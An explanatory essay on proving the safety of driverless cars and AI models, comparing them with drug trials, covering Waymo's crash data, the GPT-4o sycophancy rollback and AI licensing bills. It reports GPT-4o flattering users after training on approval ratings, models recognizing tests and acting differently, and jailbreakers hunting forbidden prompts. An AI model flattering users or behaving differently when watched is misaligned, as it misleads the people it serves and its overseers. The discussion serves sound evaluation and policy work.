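In 2016, *Driving to Safety*, by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to cars. It used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Showing that the car causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

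Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the first of those distances. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from average human drivers on the same kinds of roads in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates and percentages.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
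|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone reported injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| A pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |

These results largely settle the comparison for injuries in those places. Even with only three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes because roughly one third are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious crashes. It could not obtain the police report for every crash, but if five more had been serious, the reduction in serious crashes would still be 86%.

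The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports fewer crashes than human drivers have. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Nobody can calculate such rates for other companies, because the law makes them report crashes but not mileage.

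The data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. At the US average, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the average. Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths and says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. Showing that the cars match human drivers would take 275 million miles with no deaths, about 435 million with one, and about 580 million with two. Waymo had covered about 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Quartz (2026), so it was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it could reach 435 million within a year, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years. The fleet is growing, so it should take less time than that.

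The national average is also a poor comparison, because it includes highways and rural roads, while Waymo's figures cover only surface streets in cities with little snow. Waymo's comparison group includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures don't show that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

Waymo approves new software using a safety case, a structured argument that combines tests, simulations and engineering analysis, rather than waiting for deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it only covers situations in which people crash. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked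 into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Few human drivers would have made that mistake, so testing on human crashes would probably not have revealed it.

A reply to Kalra and Paddock on an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects more generally that nobody develops a car without taking many precautions. It is therefore more realistic to ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence people already had, but strong claims remain hard to prove because the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

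### How AI tests differ from drug trials

#### Sampling from real use

AI testing has an advantage over drug trials, because replayed conversations are much closer to a random sample of real use than trial volunteers are to a random sample of patients. However, use can change faster than a disease does. People give a more capable model harder and riskier work, and last month's conversations don't include those requests. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary programs, noting that the same operating system could be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability at one from the other.

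#### A product that stays the same

A pill sold in ten years will contain the same molecule that the trial tested, but AI developers often change a model, or the instructions and tools around it, after testing. Strictly, each change restarts the count of clean outputs, unless someone can show that the new version resembles the old one in the way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. Waymo's 271 million miles have the same weakness, because they combine many software releases and the newest release has driven only some of them.

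#### Harms that strike independently

A drug that kills 1 patient in 10,000 usually kills them at different times and places, so doctors can notice the first few deaths and stop prescribing it. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, and the same input can trigger a flaw in all of them on the same day. Telephone switches have failed together in this way. The Bell system's switches in the United States had reportedly met their target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, but on 15 January 1990 a fault in newly installed software made more than a hundred AT&T switches crash repeatedly for about nine hours. An average failure rate can therefore be accurate without showing whether failures will happen together. Ten simultaneous failures in software that runs hospitals could overwhelm everyone who would have to respond, whereas ten failures spread over a year among ten customers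 would only inconvenience each of them.

#### People who look for failures

Many people search for prompts that make an AI model do something its developer forbids, whereas almost nobody searches for the rare patient whom a drug will kill. Anyone who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and publish it, so the failure rate in ordinary use matters much less than how hard a failure is to find. A prompt that ordinary users would type once in a trillion messages is a serious problem if a skilled attacker can construct it in an afternoon.

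A developer can still apply the rule of three to deliberate attacks by counting attackers instead of prompts. If 20 experts each spend a week trying to get instructions for a weapon and none succeeds, up to 14% of similar experts could still succeed in a week. That limit applies only to people with similar skills, the same amount of time and the same techniques. A determined group could spend a year trying or invent a new kind of attack. A clean record against attackers is therefore much weaker evidence than a clean record in ordinary use, even with the same number of tests.

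#### A subject that recognizes the test

Unlike a patient's liver in a clinical trial, an AI model can often recognize that it is being tested, as OpenAI found, and may act differently as a result.

### Where AI testers have the advantage

AI testers can run experiments that drug researchers can't. They can run the old and new models on the same 200,000 conversations, while a drug trial has to compare different people. When a model fails, they can change one sentence of the prompt and see whether it fails again. They can also study dangerous situations without hurting anyone, for example by giving an agent a simulated database and seeing how often the agent deletes it.

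Tests are also quick to run, but this helps only if a system can be tested much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli noted that a system receiving one input a day could be shown to meet their flight target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. But a popular AI service answers so many queries that its users soon submit more than any tester could.

AI developers have their largest advantage over drug companies after release. Suppose a service with a billion replies a day sends a random 1% of its traffic to a new model. Detecting a doubling of a failure that normally occurs once in 100,000 replies takes about 2.4 million replies in each group, which would arrive in under six hours. A drug company would need decades to enroll that many people. If the new model is worse, the developer can switch everyone back within about a day, whereas a withdrawn drug stays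 in people's medicine cabinets. A developer can't recall an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download its internal numbers and keep a copy.

#### Releasing in steps

If a model has given a million clean replies and nobody knows anything else about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an even chance of another million clean replies, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a billion without a failure. Releasing the model gradually does not change that chance, but it reduces the number of failures that happen before someone can react.

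If the true failure rate is 1 in 10 million, giving the model all billion daily queries at once would cause about 100 failures on the first day. If the developer instead started with a million queries and doubled the number daily, the model would have handled 15 million after four days and failed once or twice. Gradual release helps only if someone notices those failures before the next doubling. It is a poor safeguard against harms that are unacceptable even once, such as help with a biological weapon.

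### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that had passed its tests but failed within days. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. Together, the changes weakened an older signal that had kept the model from flattering people.

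The offline tests, which run before any user sees a model, looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests measured flattery, so the company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it released the update.

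The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the new version agreed with users too readily. It supported their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the flattery was common and had probably appeared often in the small test. The problem was that OpenAI used users' approval as a proxy for their benefit, much as premature heartbeats had been used as a proxy for survival. Flattery raises approval, so the harm counted as a success.

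The episode also shows the value of fast withdrawal. OpenAI reversed the update within about four days, whereas encainide and flecainide had been on sale for years before a trial revealed their danger. But people noticed the flattery quickly because it was obvious in their own conversations, and they could post examples. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice would not cause such an outcry. OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release even when the metrics looked good, add tests for flattery, and let some users try new versions early. The first change matters most because it gives weight to evidence that nobody had thought to measure.

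### Approval before release

Several people have proposed that AI developers should need permission to release a powerful model, as drug companies do for new drugs. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested that licensing might be needed for the most capable models, along with risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts and monitoring afterward.

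The best argument for requiring approval before release is that it makes the company prove its case, as American drug companies have had to do since 1962. A developer that profits from a release has a reason to read an ambiguous result favorably, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Approval also forces someone to decide in advance what evidence is enough, as Merck and the FDA did for RotaTeq.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that a regulator would have trouble defining the product, since a model changes and other companies build on it. The regulator would also face harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and harms that can spread from one user to others. The FDA can ask for a trial of one drug at a set dose for a specific disease. No equivalent trial exists for a general-purpose model, because its users decide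 what to use it for. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, and they expect that better tests and experience with other forms of regulation could overcome some of these problems.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the cost of building capable models keeps falling, so a licensing requirement would not stop people who ignored it. Licensing could also leave a few companies' models running everywhere, so that one flaw would affect more people. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they add that testing a model alone often can't separate harmful use from harmless use. For example, a persuasive email could be marketing or fraud, depending on who sends it and why.

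These objections are strongest against a rule that requires developers to show that every harm is rare, which no developer could do, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. The objections are weaker against a rule about a short list of severe harms. For example, a regulator could use a randomized trial to test whether experts with the model get further toward a biological weapon than experts without it. Delay can also cause harm. If an AI system prevents more harm than it causes, as Waymo's cars appear to, more people are injured each month that its release waits for better evidence.

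Staged release is the main alternative. OpenAI tried an early form in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for disinformation. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not undo any of these steps, because anyone could keep a copy, and nobody could count the misuse that went unnoticed. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can undo each step and monitor use more closely. But if the company alone decides when to proceed, it is judging its own evidence, which is the conflict of interest that approval is meant to remove.

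#### The proposals in Congress

Three US proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | Evidence it relies on | Other main features |
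|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could still block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evidence sufficient for approval before an advanced model's release | Closest to drug approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | The findings of government evaluators working inside AI companies | Liability for unintended actions that harm third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

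The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on developers, as drug law puts it on manufacturers. A regulator could not rely on a clean test record alone. It would also have to decide which harms to test for, how many failures to tolerate across all users, and whether a change as small as the GPT-4o update needs a new approval. Developers might delay repairs if every update needed approval, but if no updates did, the model in use could soon differ from the approved one.

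The FRONTIER Act would not set a standard before anyone knows how to measure the harms, which is reasonable while tests are changing so quickly. But without a standard, a regulator may find it harder to justify blocking a model, especially if the only evidence is a suspicious pattern rather than a proven harm.

The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside companies. Unlike outside testers, they could check whether a test environment matches the real service, a mismatch that was the main source of error in OpenAI's forecasts. They could also hear from staff who think a model seems off, but they might come to see things as the company does. Most of the draft act's measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for developers to replace their models several times. Its liability rule applies once a harm has happened, so it needs no forecast and is useful for failures too rare to appear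 in any test, provided that victims can trace the harm to the model and the developer can afford to pay.
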